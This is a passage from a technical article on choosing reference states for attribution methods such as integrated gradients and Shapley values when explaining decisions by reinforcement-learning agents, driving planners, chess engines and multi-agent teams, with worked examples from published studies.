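which is what it computed before. Everything after the first layer is unchanged too, so the two networks give the same output in every situation, and their gradients also match. But with the reference fixed at zero, the factor in front of the integral changes from x to x + m, and the path starts from a different situation. The second row of the table is an example, with a shift of −25 in speed and a compensating +5 in the constant.

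They demonstrated this on handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other received values from −1 to 0, and both classified 98.3 percent of the digits correctly. With a zero reference, integrated gradients produced different maps for the two networks because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. The maps were identical when the reference was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in each encoding.

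The lowest-pixel reference failed when the shift had a pattern. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to every input and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it. The adjusted network behaved identically to the original, but the explanation of a digit visibly contained a cat, whether the reference was zero or the lowest pixel value.

The cat appears only because the reference did not shift along with the inputs, so the experiment is less damaging to integrated gradients than it looks. It is a good argument for defining a reference by the situation it represents instead of by its numerical value.

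For structured observations, though, patterned shifts are routine, unlike adding a cat to every photograph. Each column of an agent's record has its own zero point, which a designer may have chosen for convenience. A reference that uses each column's mean moves with any such shift, and standardising the data does this automatically by setting each mean to zero. Kindermans and colleagues accept that suitable normalisation would have fixed many of the methods they tested, but warn that it would not be enough for every transformation. Taking logarithms is one example. The mean of a 10-metre gap and a 90-metre gap is 50 metres, but the mean of their logarithms corresponds to 30 metres.

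### A balanced state that never occurs

Zero can have a clear physical meaning and still be a poor reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests attribution on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection that is a standard example of chaos. Three numbers change according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

If all three variables are zero, their rates of change are too, and the system stays there forever. Zero therefore looks like an ideal neutral state. The correct forecast from zero is also zero, so zero meets the requirement that the reference produce a near-zero output, which *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) still uses to choose the reference for a robot's model.

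But the balance at zero is unstable. A small disturbance grows exponentially at a rate of about 11.8 per unit of time, or roughly 19-fold over the 0.25 units that the study's network forecasts. In the long run, the system circles through a butterfly-shaped set of states that doesn't include zero. Attributions from raw zero therefore explain departures from a state outside that set. After standardisation, zero is the mean state, and the attributions explain departures from the mean prediction.

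The paper makes this point about a simpler method, which multiplies each input by its gradient and so implicitly uses zero as the reference. The paper used the mean as the reference for integrated gradients, but the same reasoning applies to integrated gradients computed from zero.

### A direct comparison in particle physics

Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) give evidence in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* that zero performs worse in practice. They trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from those produced by ten known background processes. The inputs were physical quantities such as momenta, masses and distances between particles. They had three objections to zero before they started: some features can't be zero, a zero can carry information (a rotation angle of zero is a specific direction), and an all-zero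 collision isn't a physical object.

They instead computed attributions using about 200 background collisions as references, 20 from each process, and averaged the results. They did this for 5,000 heavy-quark collisions. To judge the rankings, they retrained the network on only the top few features, then added more in order of rank. Up to about 15 features, the network was consistently more accurate with features ranked using background references than with those ranked using zero. A measure of how well the network could detect the new particle showed a similar trend.

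Total transverse momentum ranked first with every reference. With the zero reference, neither the momentum of the electron or muon nor the missing energy ranked in the top five, though physicists would expect both to be high in these collisions. The masses of some particle jets, which hardly separate the two classes, did rank in the top five with both the zero reference and the plain background average. They ranked much lower only when Bardhan and colleagues weighted each background process by how often it occurs.

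The retraining test measures which features help to separate heavy-quark collisions from background. Attribution against a background reference measures the same thing, so the test suits that reference. The test also assesses a ranking averaged over thousands of collisions, not the explanation of any single one. An agent usually has no background class. The study shows that a zero reference can pick out less useful features in structured data, but it does not show that an average of other states would explain an agent's decisions better.

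### When zero is defensible

Zero is a reasonable reference for a feature if it is a true physical or count zero (such as no speed or no waiting jobs), occurs in the agent's experience, and has the meaning the user wants. The whole record has to pass the same test, as the pendulum shows. The balanced pole passes, and so does an empty occupancy grid if the agent sometimes drove alone. The landing pad's coordinates are zero only because the designers put the origin there, so a user should choose that state only to compare a decision with the end of the task. The features don't all have to be zero, so a user can set the number of waiting jobs to zero and give the others different values. Reporting the reference in its original, unscaled units lets readers see which state was chosen.

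Designers can also train a model to treat zeros as neutral. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) used a molecule with all-zero features as its reference, but the network gave it a neutral prediction of 0.5 only after training on batches that included it. Each batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules and 66 copies of the blank one, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0. An agent's designers could add blank observations to its training in a similar way, but they would have to decide what the agent should do when it sees one. The explanations would also describe the retrained agent, which may not behave like the original.

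## Is the average state, or a chosen moment of the task, a neutral one?

A user who standardises an agent's observations and then sets the reference to zero has chosen the average state, perhaps without noticing. The average is usually a more sensible reference than a raw zero. It is easy to compute from a log, has the right units and keeps its meaning when a designer moves a feature's zero point. It also suits the common question of what was unusual about the situation. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, consider this reference typically very informative to scientists, because it credits features whose departure from normal affected the output.

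The drawback of using the average state as the reference is that features close to their average get little credit. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* treats this as correct, since near-average conditions have little influence on a forecast. For an agent, this can be misleading, because a feature that rarely moves far from its average will rarely seem to matter.

### Averages that never happen

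The invented braking agent's average state contained half a car, and averaging directions can fail too. Compass headings of 350 and 10 degrees are both nearly north, but their average is 180 degrees, which is due south. Recording each heading's cosine and sine instead of its angle fixes this example. But if a pendulum spends equal time at every angle, its average cosine and sine are both zero, which is the same impossible observation as the all-zero reference.

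Averaging does preserve some constraints. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) warns that methods which mix values from different records can create patients with systolic blood pressure below diastolic. The average patient doesn't have this problem, because if systolic pressure is higher in every record, it is also higher on average and at every point on the straight line from the average patient to a real one. Shapley values can still create an impossible patient, for example by combining an average systolic pressure of 120 with an observed diastolic pressure of 125. The mean is therefore safest for path-based attribution of continuous quantities with simple limits, and riskiest when the record contains flags, categories or angles.

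A user who wants a typical state that actually occurred can use the logged state closest to the average as the reference. The explanation then also depends on anything unusual about that moment.

### The action at the average state is not the average action

Suppose an agent's braking force is 3 minus a tenth of the gap in metres, and zero for gaps above 30 metres. The force is 2 at a gap of 10 metres and 0 at a gap of 90, so the average force over these two states is 1. But at the average gap of 50 metres, the force is 0. An explanation of the braking at 10 metres therefore divides a total of 2 among the agent's observations if the reference is the average state, but a total of 1 if the reference is the average action. The two references give the same total when the policy is a weighted sum of its observations, but few trained policies are that simple.

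When no features are known, Beechey and colleagues take the agent's output to be its average over the states it visits. They prove that this average is the best single guess at the action's probability, as measured by mean squared error. This is a good reason to use it, but the average summarises many states and may not equal the output at any of them. Integrated gradients must start from a particular state, so in general it can match this average only by averaging attributions over many references.

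Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) trained an agent to control a car's speed on a single-lane road in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*. The agent observes seven quantities, including its own speed, the current speed limit and the next two limits, and outputs a command between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). They explained its decisions with an approximation of Shapley values, using states from a test run for comparison. The explanations start from a value of 0.08, which they interpret as the action the agent selects when the state is unknown. But the agent never faces an unknown state, so it is safer to read 0.08 as roughly its average command during the test run.

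The agent accelerated fully 270 metres into the route. The speed limit of 33.3 metres per second contributed +1.45, the car's speed of 21.7 contributed −0.78, and its previous acceleration contributed +0.09. The other four features together contributed the remaining 0.16.

These numbers depend on the route. The limit had risen to 33.3 only about 20 metres earlier, so it differed from its value over much of the run. If the limit had been 33.3 throughout, it would have received no credit. Something similar may have happened to the distance to the second upcoming speed limit, which stayed at 150 metres for the whole run. Liessner and colleagues concluded from the small attributions that information about this second limit seems less important to the agent. But if the references came from that run alone, the distance's attribution had to be zero, whatever the agent had learned about it.

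### Which states go into the average?

An agent's decisions affect which states it meets, so the average state depends on the policy as well as the task. The hypothetical agent in the earlier example with standardised inputs had a preference for braking of 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × gap. Its average speed was 20 metres per second and its average gap was 50 metres, and the attributions were −1.0 for speed and +4.2 for the gap.

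Suppose the agent's designers retrain only the part that chooses lanes. It learns to use quieter lanes, so the average speed becomes 18 metres per second and the average gap 70 metres. The braking rule is unchanged, but in the same situation speed now gets −0.6 and the gap +6.2. Someone comparing the two explanations could easily conclude that the agent had become more sensitive to gaps.

Some methods include this dependence on the policy on purpose. Beechey and colleagues weight each state by how often the policy visits it, and *ReShap* (2026), a newer method for agents with many inputs, also fills in missing features from the states the policy visits. This makes sense for describing one agent in its normal surroundings. When comparing an agent before and after retraining, it is better to compute the average once and use it for both versions. That average may be less typical of the states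 the retrained agent visits, but both versions are then measured against the same reference.

Users also have to decide which part of the agent's experience to average:

| Average over | Question it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All of training | How does this differ from everything the agent has met? | Includes early, clumsy behaviour |
| Evaluation episodes | How does this differ from normal operation? | Depends on the test scenarios |
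| A recent window | What has changed lately? | Steady conditions get no credit |
| The same time or phase | What is unusual for this point in the task? | Whatever defines the phase gets little or no credit |

Using the average of a recent window can leave a preference entirely unexplained. Suppose the same hypothetical agent has been braking down a long hill, at a steady 15 metres per second and 8 metres behind another car. The window's average soon equals the current state, so every attribution is zero, although the agent still prefers braking by 2.2. A running average over the agent's whole history reacts more slowly, and may be closer to what the spacecraft-landing demonstration *Deep Reinforcement Learning Explainability* offers.

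Averages for one phase of the task resemble the day-of-year averages that weather researchers use. For a spacecraft landing on a pad, a user could average all logged states at a similar height. This would avoid comparing a touchdown with the start of a descent, but height would get almost no credit. Averaging by step number is less reliable, because step 200 may be a touchdown in one episode and a hover in another.

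Mamalakis and colleagues show that the choice of averaging period can reverse the sign of an attribution. They trained a network to take a map of one year's temperatures from a climate simulation and estimate the global average temperature, with random year-to-year fluctuations removed. The network estimated 15.4°C for a 2022 map and 14.1°C for the average map of 1850–1880, which left 1.3 degrees of warming to explain. The Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean, among other regions, had positive attributions. For the average map of 2070–2100, the network estimated 18°C. Many of the same regions now had negative attributions, because they helped make 2022 cooler by 2.6 degrees.

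They also used a single moment as the reference, the year 2025 in the same simulation. The output there was 15.7°C, which left only −0.3 degrees to explain, and the north Pacific and Southern Ocean stood out most. With an all-zero map as the reference, most of the 15.4 degrees was attributed to the tropics and nearby latitudes, and the Himalayas no longer stood out.

The high latitudes got little credit with either average as the reference, although they had warmed a great deal, so the attributions did not simply map the differences from the reference. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable signal. Their task was nearly linear, so it probably mattered little whether an average map was realistic. Realism would matter more for an agent that reacts to whether an object is present.

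### The start, the goal and the crane

Taking the reference from a moment in the task avoids blending different states. The start of an episode, the goal, a rest position and the previous step are usually real states, and people can picture them. But an agent's decisions in these states are often far from neutral. A delivery robot at its starting point should set off. A pendulum hanging at rest needs a push to swing upright, and pushing left or right works equally well, so a tiny change in the angle might reverse the push.

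Wang, Mase and Egi (2020), in *Attribution-based Salience Method towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, compared three such moments for an agent that controls a crane. The crane's trolley moves along a rail with a load hanging from it on a wire. The load swings when the trolley speeds up or slows down, and the agent has to deliver it quickly with almost no swing at the end. The agent observes the distance travelled, the trolley's speed, the angle of the wire and how fast that angle is changing. At each step it chooses between accelerating towards 0.73 metres per second and slowing towards a stop. It uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward for each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

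Wang and colleagues explained which action the agent chose, not its estimates. They used KernelSHAP, a common way to approximate Shapley values, at every moment of a run. They thought the usual references, zeros or the training average, suited agents poorly, because an agent produces its own training data as it explores. They instead took the reference from the run itself. The most important input in each phase depended on which moment they picked:

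| Reference | Early in the run | In the middle | Near the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Trolley speed | Wire angle | Distance travelled |
| Middle | Distance travelled | Distance fades, and other inputs grow at around 8 seconds | Distance travelled |
| Goal | Distance travelled | Not reported separately | Trolley speed |

One could predict much of this table without knowing anything about the agent. Distance gets the most credit when the trolley is far from the reference position, which happens late in the run if the reference is the start, early if it is the goal, and at both ends of the run if it is the middle. Almost any agent that uses distance could produce this pattern. Similarly, as the trolley approaches the goal, its distance is close to the goal reference but its speed is not, so speed gets more of the credit.

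If the agent takes the same action at the observed state and at the reference, attributions for the chosen action must sum to zero, so negative attributions must offset any positive ones. This may be partly why distance and speed had roughly equal attributions in opposite directions when the goal was the reference. Integrated gradients could not explain the chosen action, because it jumps from one value to the other and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. To repeat the experiment with integrated gradients, a researcher could explain the difference between the two reward estimates instead.

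### Choosing by fit with intuition

Wang and colleagues chose among the three references by asking which explanation made sense to people who know cranes. Experts accelerate, hold top speed and slow down near the goal, and the start reference seemed to fit these phases. They expected more complicated tasks to need different references for different phases, and did not settle how best to include expert knowledge.

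However, the explanation Wang and colleagues preferred doesn't match what an operator pays attention to. By their account, an operator first watches distance and speed, stops near the goal, and then waits for the right wire angle to remove the swing with small movements. The agent is faster than a person because it corrects the swing while travelling at high speed. They admit that this might surprise operators, though they think it becomes intuitive afterwards. The goal reference made distance and speed the main inputs, which arguably matches an operator's habits better, so even in this experiment intuition does not clearly favour the start reference.

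People can also reject a true explanation because it is counterintuitive. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that plays Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent's policy is designed to be readable, so it can be explained without a reference state. The agent relied on the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

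The explanation may be correct even though it gives the ball no credit, because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. The paper examined this further with versions of the game in which the opponent was invisible or stopped moving after returning the ball. Anyone who chose a reference because its explanations matched their intuition would probably have rejected one that gave the ball no credit.

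Experts can use their knowledge to judge an agent or a reference, but not both at once. Liessner and colleagues suggest that if their agent accelerated more when its speed was already very high, this would be a strong sign of misbehaviour. That inference only works if they chose the reference without relying on the same knowledge. A user who keeps changing the reference until the explanation looks sensible may never notice that the agent misbehaves.

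### Comparing with the previous step

The previous step is an especially realistic reference, because the agent was just there. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for models that monitor hospital patients, since doctors often care about how a prediction has changed. For example, a 50 percent risk of sepsis is good news if the risk was 90 percent before, and bad news if it was 10 percent.

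Kim and colleagues also measured how realistic different replacement values are. They replaced parts of patient records and used a separate model to score how far the results were from normal data, so a lower score means a more realistic record. Zeros scored 0.840, averages 0.222 and the previous values 0.093.

The SWING method uses the stretch of record ending one step earlier as the reference. To compare times further apart, it passes through the real records in between. For neighbouring steps, its attributions correlated at 0.40 with the changes in output when the researchers removed inputs, compared with 0.17 for ordinary integrated gradients.

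References from further back generally did worse. In one test, Kim and colleagues removed the 50 inputs that each version ranked least important, which should hardly change the output. The measured change was 60 with a reference one step back, 69 with one three steps back and 77 with one ten steps back. But these tests replaced the removed inputs with their previous values, so they probably favour a method that also uses previous values as its reference.

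Comparing with the previous step can explain why an agent just started braking, but not why it is still braking when nothing has changed. The car on the long hill again gets zero attributions, this time after a single step in which its observations don't change.

### Following the states the agents passed through

An agent's own history can supply the path as well as the reference. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to train teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, but the whole team receives a single reward, so it is hard to tell how much each agent contributed. A central network called a critic estimates the team's future reward from all the agents' observations and actions. The method divides this estimate among the agents and uses each agent's share as its training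 target.

Their reference is the end of the episode. No more reward can follow, so its value is zero by definition. The path runs back from there through every recorded step to the current one, with a short straight line between neighbouring steps. Write Q(t) for the critic's estimate at step t, and T for the last step. Since Q(T) = 0,

Q(t) = [Q(t) − Q(t+1)] + [Q(t+1) − Q(t+2)] + … + [Q(T−1) − Q(T)]

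Integrated gradients divides each bracket completely among the inputs. The attributions for one agent's inputs add up to that agent's share, and the shares add up to the whole estimate, not just to a difference between two estimates.

The path also stays close to states the team has encountered. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier method, RUDDER, for using an all-zero reference and a straight-line path that ignores what happened in the episode. Their path has many more segments, but using five points on each segment worked about as well as using 10 or 25.

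On a hard map with eight units on each side, their teams won a median of 85 percent of battles, compared with 16 percent for the best competing method. On the three easiest maps, they won 94 or 95 percent, while the best competitors won 100 percent. This suggests that the shares are useful for training, but it doesn't show how much the path helped, because the critic also had a new design and the follow-up tests varied the critic and the number of points, not the path.

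The method has larger drawbacks for explaining a decision. It needs a finished episode, so it can't explain a decision as it happens. The explanation also depends on what happened after the decision. For example, two robots are carrying a load, and their expected reward is a × b, where a and b are their battery levels. Both batteries are full, so a = b = 1 and the expected reward is 1. The episode ends when both are empty.

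If the first robot's battery runs out first, the path back from the end raises b while a is still 0, which doesn't change the estimate. It then raises a from 0 to 1 while b is 1, so the first robot gets all the credit. If the second robot's battery runs out first, the second robot gets all the credit. The explained state and the estimate are the same in both cases. A straight line from the end would give each robot half the credit.

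The final state of an episode also works less well as a reference when the explained output is an action. The future reward there is zero by definition, but that doesn't make an agent indifferent between braking and keeping speed. Even a critic, which estimates future reward, may not output zero at the final state, and the attributions sum to its whole estimate only if it does.

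## What happens when other objects are taken out of the scene?

An empty-scene reference removes the other objects and changes nothing else, whereas a goal or starting state can differ from the observed state in every feature at once. In the driving record with one car behind the agent and one ahead, the reference keeps the agent's own row and replaces the other two with unused rows. The attributions then divide up the difference that the other cars make to the decision.

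Removing other objects from the scene suits a common type of question about agents, such as which car made the agent brake. But the user has to decide what "removed" means for every field in the record, and those decisions can change the answer.

### Building an empty scene

In the driving record, everything about a car is in one row, but in other observations the information about an object is spread over several fields. Suppose the agent also observes the number of nearby cars and the distance to the nearest one, which is about 9 metres. If the user removes the car ahead, the count has to fall from 2 to 1, and the distance has to rise to 15 metres, because the car behind is now the nearest. Otherwise the record is inconsistent, and the policy may be responding to the inconsistency.

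The agent's own motion can also reveal an object that has been removed from the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) edits an object out of a driving model's camera images and reruns the model, but keeps the record of the car's recent motion. If the car had been slowing down for that object, the record still shows the slowdown. A small change in the plan could then mean that the object hardly mattered, or that the model was still responding to the object's effect on the car's speed.

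There are several ways to code the absence itself:

| Coding | What the policy receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros and a presence flag | A row of zeros | The policy may respond to the zero position as well as the flag |
| Mask | The row, with an instruction to skip it | Works only if the network supports masks |
| Shorter list | No row at all | The remaining objects may change places in the list |
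| Cut link | No signal from that object | Works only if the network links objects explicitly |
| Neutral internal feature | A slot containing zeros or an average | The network may never have met that content |

The safest way to code a removed object is to use the values the agent received in training when no object was there. If the agent always trained in heavy traffic, no coding is safe, because any empty road is outside its training distribution.

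Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, show that shortening the list of objects given to a network may not be harmless. They studied PlanT 2.0, which plans a car's speed and path from a list of nearby objects. Shuffling the same objects could change the planned speed by 2.0 metres per second and the path by 1.5 metres. These are 99th percentiles, so most shuffles had smaller effects. They therefore count an object as relevant only if removing it changes the speed or the path by more than that. Anyone who uses an empty scene with such a network should first measure how much shuffling changes its output.

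### Cars that fade in

Integrated gradients moves along a straight line from the empty scene to the observed one, so the objects fade in. If the empty rows contain zeros, the objects also change position. In the observed scene, the car ahead is 8 metres in front of the agent and 4 metres to the side. Halfway along the line, its presence flag is 0.5, and it is 4 metres in front and 2 metres to the side. Near the start of the line, its presence flag is close to 0, and it is almost on top of the agent. The attributions include the policy's response to all of these scenes.

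As with the half-present car, this can distort the credit, including how much each object gets if there are several. One remedy is to add and remove only whole objects. For two cars A and B, write f(A) for the policy's output when only A is there, and blend the outputs for the four possible scenes:

F(a, b) = (1 − a)(1 − b) f(none) + a(1 − b) f(A) + (1 − a)b f(B) + ab f(A, B)

The numbers a and b are only weights, so the policy never receives half a car. Integrated gradients on F, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives car A

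∫₀¹ {(1 − α)[f(A) − f(none)] + α[f(A, B) − f(B)]} dα = ½[f(A) − f(none)] + ½[f(A, B) − f(B)]

This is car A's Shapley value, with each car treated as one feature. The same calculation works for any number of objects, but n objects require 2ⁿ scenes. Ten cars require 1,024, so in crowded scenes users have to work with a sample of these combinations.

The other remedy is to leave every object in place and integrate only over continuous features. For the invented braking agent, the reference could have the car 40 metres ahead instead of 10, with the flag at 1 throughout. The gap then gets the full credit of 2. This explains why the agent brakes for a car so close, but the car's presence gets no credit because the reference scene is no longer empty.

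### Removing one object or adding one

Many studies use no path and remove one object at a time. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, show how this can fail. The agent's car is waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two other cars approach. If either one is removed, the agent still has to wait for the other, so both look irrelevant. They instead start with an empty scene and add one object at a time. Either approaching car is enough to make the agent wait, so both count as relevant.

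Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose there are two lanes with a slow car in each, and the agent brakes only because it can't get past. With just one of the slow cars on the road, the agent overtakes without braking, so neither seems to cause the braking. Single removal handles this case well, because removing either car frees a lane. If the output is 1 when the agent waits or brakes and 0 otherwise, the two cars get these credits:

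| Method | T-junction, where either car is enough | Two lanes, where it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one car from the full scene | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Add one car to the empty scene | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values with whole cars | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Only the Shapley values add up to the difference between the full and empty scenes, which is 1 in both cases. The user therefore has to choose which partly filled scenes to include, as well as the empty scene.

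Lusvarghi and colleagues applied their method to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 10,000 simulated scenes at one junction. They measured how far an object shifted the self-driving car's planned positions over the next five seconds. In one scene, an approaching car shifted them by 6.1 metres on average. In another, a car that stopped to give way did not shift them, although human annotators had labelled such a car as relevant in an earlier dataset.

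However, the planner also received each car's future path, which came from a simulation with all the traffic. A car that was going to stop for the car in front of it would still stop when it was alone in the scene. Its future path is another field that should change when the other objects are removed.

### A chessboard with only the kings

Chess has an unusually clear empty scene. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, explains how the chess program Stockfish evaluates a position, using the individual pieces as features. Stockfish's score s is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and is positive when White is ahead. Spinnato converts it to White's probability of winning:

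p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 s))

The reference is a board with only the two kings. Chess programs score it as a draw, so White's win probability is 0.5. This value favours neither side and requires no training data. An advantage of one pawn raises the probability to about 0.59. In one position, two white rooks exactly balance a black queen. The probability is again 0.5, the same as the reference, so the attributions sum to zero, but the individual pieces still get large attributions that cancel out.

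The kings-only board works as a reference because Spinnato explains an evaluation, but it would be much less useful for explaining a move. If the program moves a bishop, that move isn't legal on a board with only kings, so it has no score there to compare.

Even for evaluations, removing pieces can produce illegal positions. For example, it may leave a king in check when it is the other side's turn to move. Spinnato then switches whose turn it is. This often makes the position legal, but it changes a second feature, so the missing piece may get credit for the change of turn. Switching can't help if both kings are in check. If the board is still illegal, Spinnato gives it a value of 0.5. If White's chance of winning was 0.9 before the removal, the piece then seems to be worth 0.4 in that comparison, whatever its role in the position.

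Removing a piece leaves other details of the position unchanged, including castling rights. The procedure as described could therefore leave a player with the right to castle with a rook that is no longer there. Stockfish also gets 5 seconds for the original position but only 0.1 seconds for each altered one, so some of the difference between them may come from the shorter search.

The most striking example is a position that Black is winning easily. White's pawn on f4 gets credit in Black's favour, because White could deliver checkmate on several of the altered boards if the pawn were gone. Removing the pawn opens a line of attack for White, so an empty square isn't automatically neutral.

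Spinnato is frank about the limits:

- Neither king can get any credit. In one position, the best move is a king move, but the method can't show that the king matters.
- Many of the altered boards could never arise from the actual game.
- The practical limit is around 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes about five minutes.
- A piece's credit is an average over many boards, so it isn't the change that would follow from removing the piece from the actual position.

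That last point separates Spinnato's method from the one that Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, use. They define the value of piece x in position P as

v = E(P) − E(P without x)

where E is Stockfish's evaluation. They say they take this definition from Spinnato, but it is single removal, which Spinnato explicitly distinguishes from Shapley values. If either of two pieces could deliver checkmate alone, single removal may give both almost no value, like the two cars at the T-junction. The values also have no common reference, because each piece is compared with a different board, and they need not sum to anything meaningful.

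Tang and colleagues skipped a piece if removing it made the position illegal, rather than invent a score. They could not compute about 1 percent of the values, either for this reason or because Stockfish behaved inconsistently. They then trained networks on grandmaster games to predict the remaining values. On one set of games, the average error was 78 centipawns for a network that received only the piece and its square, and 65 for one that also received the whole board. A piece's value therefore depends on what else is on the board, so it matters whether other pieces are present when it is removed.

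### Neighbours that make no difference

Removing other people from a scene can show that a model ignores them. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied networks that predict where a pedestrian, vehicle or basketball player will go next. These networks receive the same kind of record as many agents, although they do not choose actions. The researchers used Shapley values to explain the accuracy of the predictions, not the predictions themselves.

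The networks treat a scene as a graph, with links from each neighbour to the person whose path they predict. To remove a neighbour, Makansi and colleagues cut its link. Some networks average the signals from all neighbours, so cutting one of two links doubles the weight of the other. This is correct because the other link would have the same weight if the removed neighbour had never been there.

On three widely used datasets of pedestrians and traffic, even the most influential neighbour contributed almost nothing. A random person added to the scene contributed about as much as a real neighbour. The other players did matter in basketball games. For one network, removing all neighbours raised the error in the final position from 5.22 to 11.18 in basketball, but only from 0.43 to 0.44 in a driving dataset.

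As a check, they replaced a basketball player with a random player from another game instead of removing the player, and reached the same conclusions. This is reassuring, though the check covered one network and one dataset.

The person's own past got the most credit on every dataset, but that result depends more on the reference. A network can't predict a path for someone with no past, so Makansi and colleagues replaced the past with a motionless one, which strongly suggests that the person will stay put. If the person was walking, the prediction becomes much worse, and the real past gets a lot of credit because it removes an error that the reference introduced.

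Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, noticed this problem when they applied integrated gradients to a similar network. They set each object's type and identity number to zero to represent a nonexistent object. For positions, speeds and headings, they added random noise instead, because a speed of zero means a vehicle has stopped. This gives each field a sensible reference, but integrated gradients still follows a straight line from the reference to the real input. As an identity number rises from 0 to 6, it passes through 1 to 5, which may belong to other objects in the scene.

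### Which road users affect a planner?

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed road users from SparseDrive, a planner that works from camera images and builds an internal feature for each road user it detects. They set one feature at a time to zero, leaving its slot in place, and measured how far the planned path moved. They did this for 4,016 detections in 81 frames.

Removing a road user that could physically affect the car, such as a vehicle ahead in its lane, changed the plan by 0.046 on average (as a fraction of the plan). Removing one that could not, such as a vehicle far to the side, changed it by 0.005 on average. But removing the most influential of these irrelevant road users in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant one.

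Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner sometimes relies heavily on objects that should not matter. They may be right, but they compare the largest of many values in each frame with an average, which would make the irrelevant road users look influential even if the differences were noise. The zeroed feature may also be unlike anything in the planner's training data. Repeating the test with an average feature or a special "null" feature, which their general method allows, would help show how much of the effect comes from the zeros.

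Some researchers avoid choosing a reference by using attention weights, which control how much information a network passes from each object to its output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared these weights with single removal in more than 80,000 scenes. On straight single-lane roads, where only one object ever mattered, attention identified it 98 percent of the time, but when two objects mattered, it identified only about half of them. Single removal can also miss objects that matter at junctions, but these results give little reason to trust attention as a substitute.

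### Teammates who do nothing

Removing another agent is harder than removing an object, because the user must decide what replaces its actions. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) used Shapley values to divide a team's reward among its members. They tried three substitutes for a missing member's actions: no action, random actions, and the actions of a randomly chosen teammate.

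In a game where six agents harvest apples, replacing an excluded agent with one that does nothing gave Shapley values that differed by an average of 73.1 reward units from those given by two active substitutes. The active substitutes differed from each other by only 20.5. The first gap is large given that the whole team earned around 450. Heuillet and colleagues consider doing nothing the most neutral option because agents that act at random can destroy apple trees or bump into the edge of the map.

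The choice of substitute also changes the total to be divided, because it changes the reward the team would earn if every agent were replaced. Agents that act at random may harvest some apples, while agents that do nothing harvest none.

An idle agent is still on the map, where it can get in the way. When Heuillet and colleagues simulated absence by making agents idle, one of the six harvesters had a Shapley value near zero. They then removed that harvester from the map, and the team's reward and the other agents' Shapley values hardly changed, so idleness and absence were nearly equivalent in this case. The two would differ on a motorway, where a car that does nothing either keeps rolling or blocks a lane.

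Researchers who train teams have faced the same choice for decades. A difference reward compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action c:

D = r(all actions) − r(the others' actions, c)

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) uses a default that sets the agent's part of the record to zero, loosely as if the agent "had never existed". In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, each agent chooses one night of the week to visit a bar, and the default is a row of zeros, meaning no night. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* instead picks the default from the moves available to the agent.

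The choice of default action matters less for training than for explanation. Suppose a team earns 10 when a robot pushes a box, 6 when the robot stands still and 2 when it drives backwards. Pushing gets a credit of 4 if the default is standing still and 8 if it is driving backwards. If another action would earn the team 7, its credit is 1 or 5. Pushing is better by 3 either way, so the robot can learn the right action from either default. But the estimate of how much the robot contributed by pushing is twice as large with one default as with the other.

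Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that a default action can be hard to choose. They compare the value of the chosen action with the average value of all the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely its policy is to choose each one. If the robot pushes half the time and takes each of the other two actions a quarter of the time, the average is 7 and pushing gets a credit of 3. If it always pushes, the average is 10 and pushing gets no credit, however essential pushing is to the team.

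*Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) draws the default from the agent's own past actions. This is convenient for steering, where there are infinitely many possible actions and going straight is not neutral. But as the agent settles into a habit, the default increasingly resembles what it does anyway. That helps training but has the same drawback for explaining an agent's contribution.

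### Missing fields for language-model agents

A language-model agent often receives structured records from tools, such as a flight search that returns a price and the number of seats left. To test whether the seat count affected the agent's decision, a user could delete the field, set it to null or replace it with a mask. These changes can affect the model differently. A deleted field may suggest that the tool never reports seats, while a null may suggest that the search failed, which could prompt the agent to search again. No studies seem to compare these options for a single agent's tool results.

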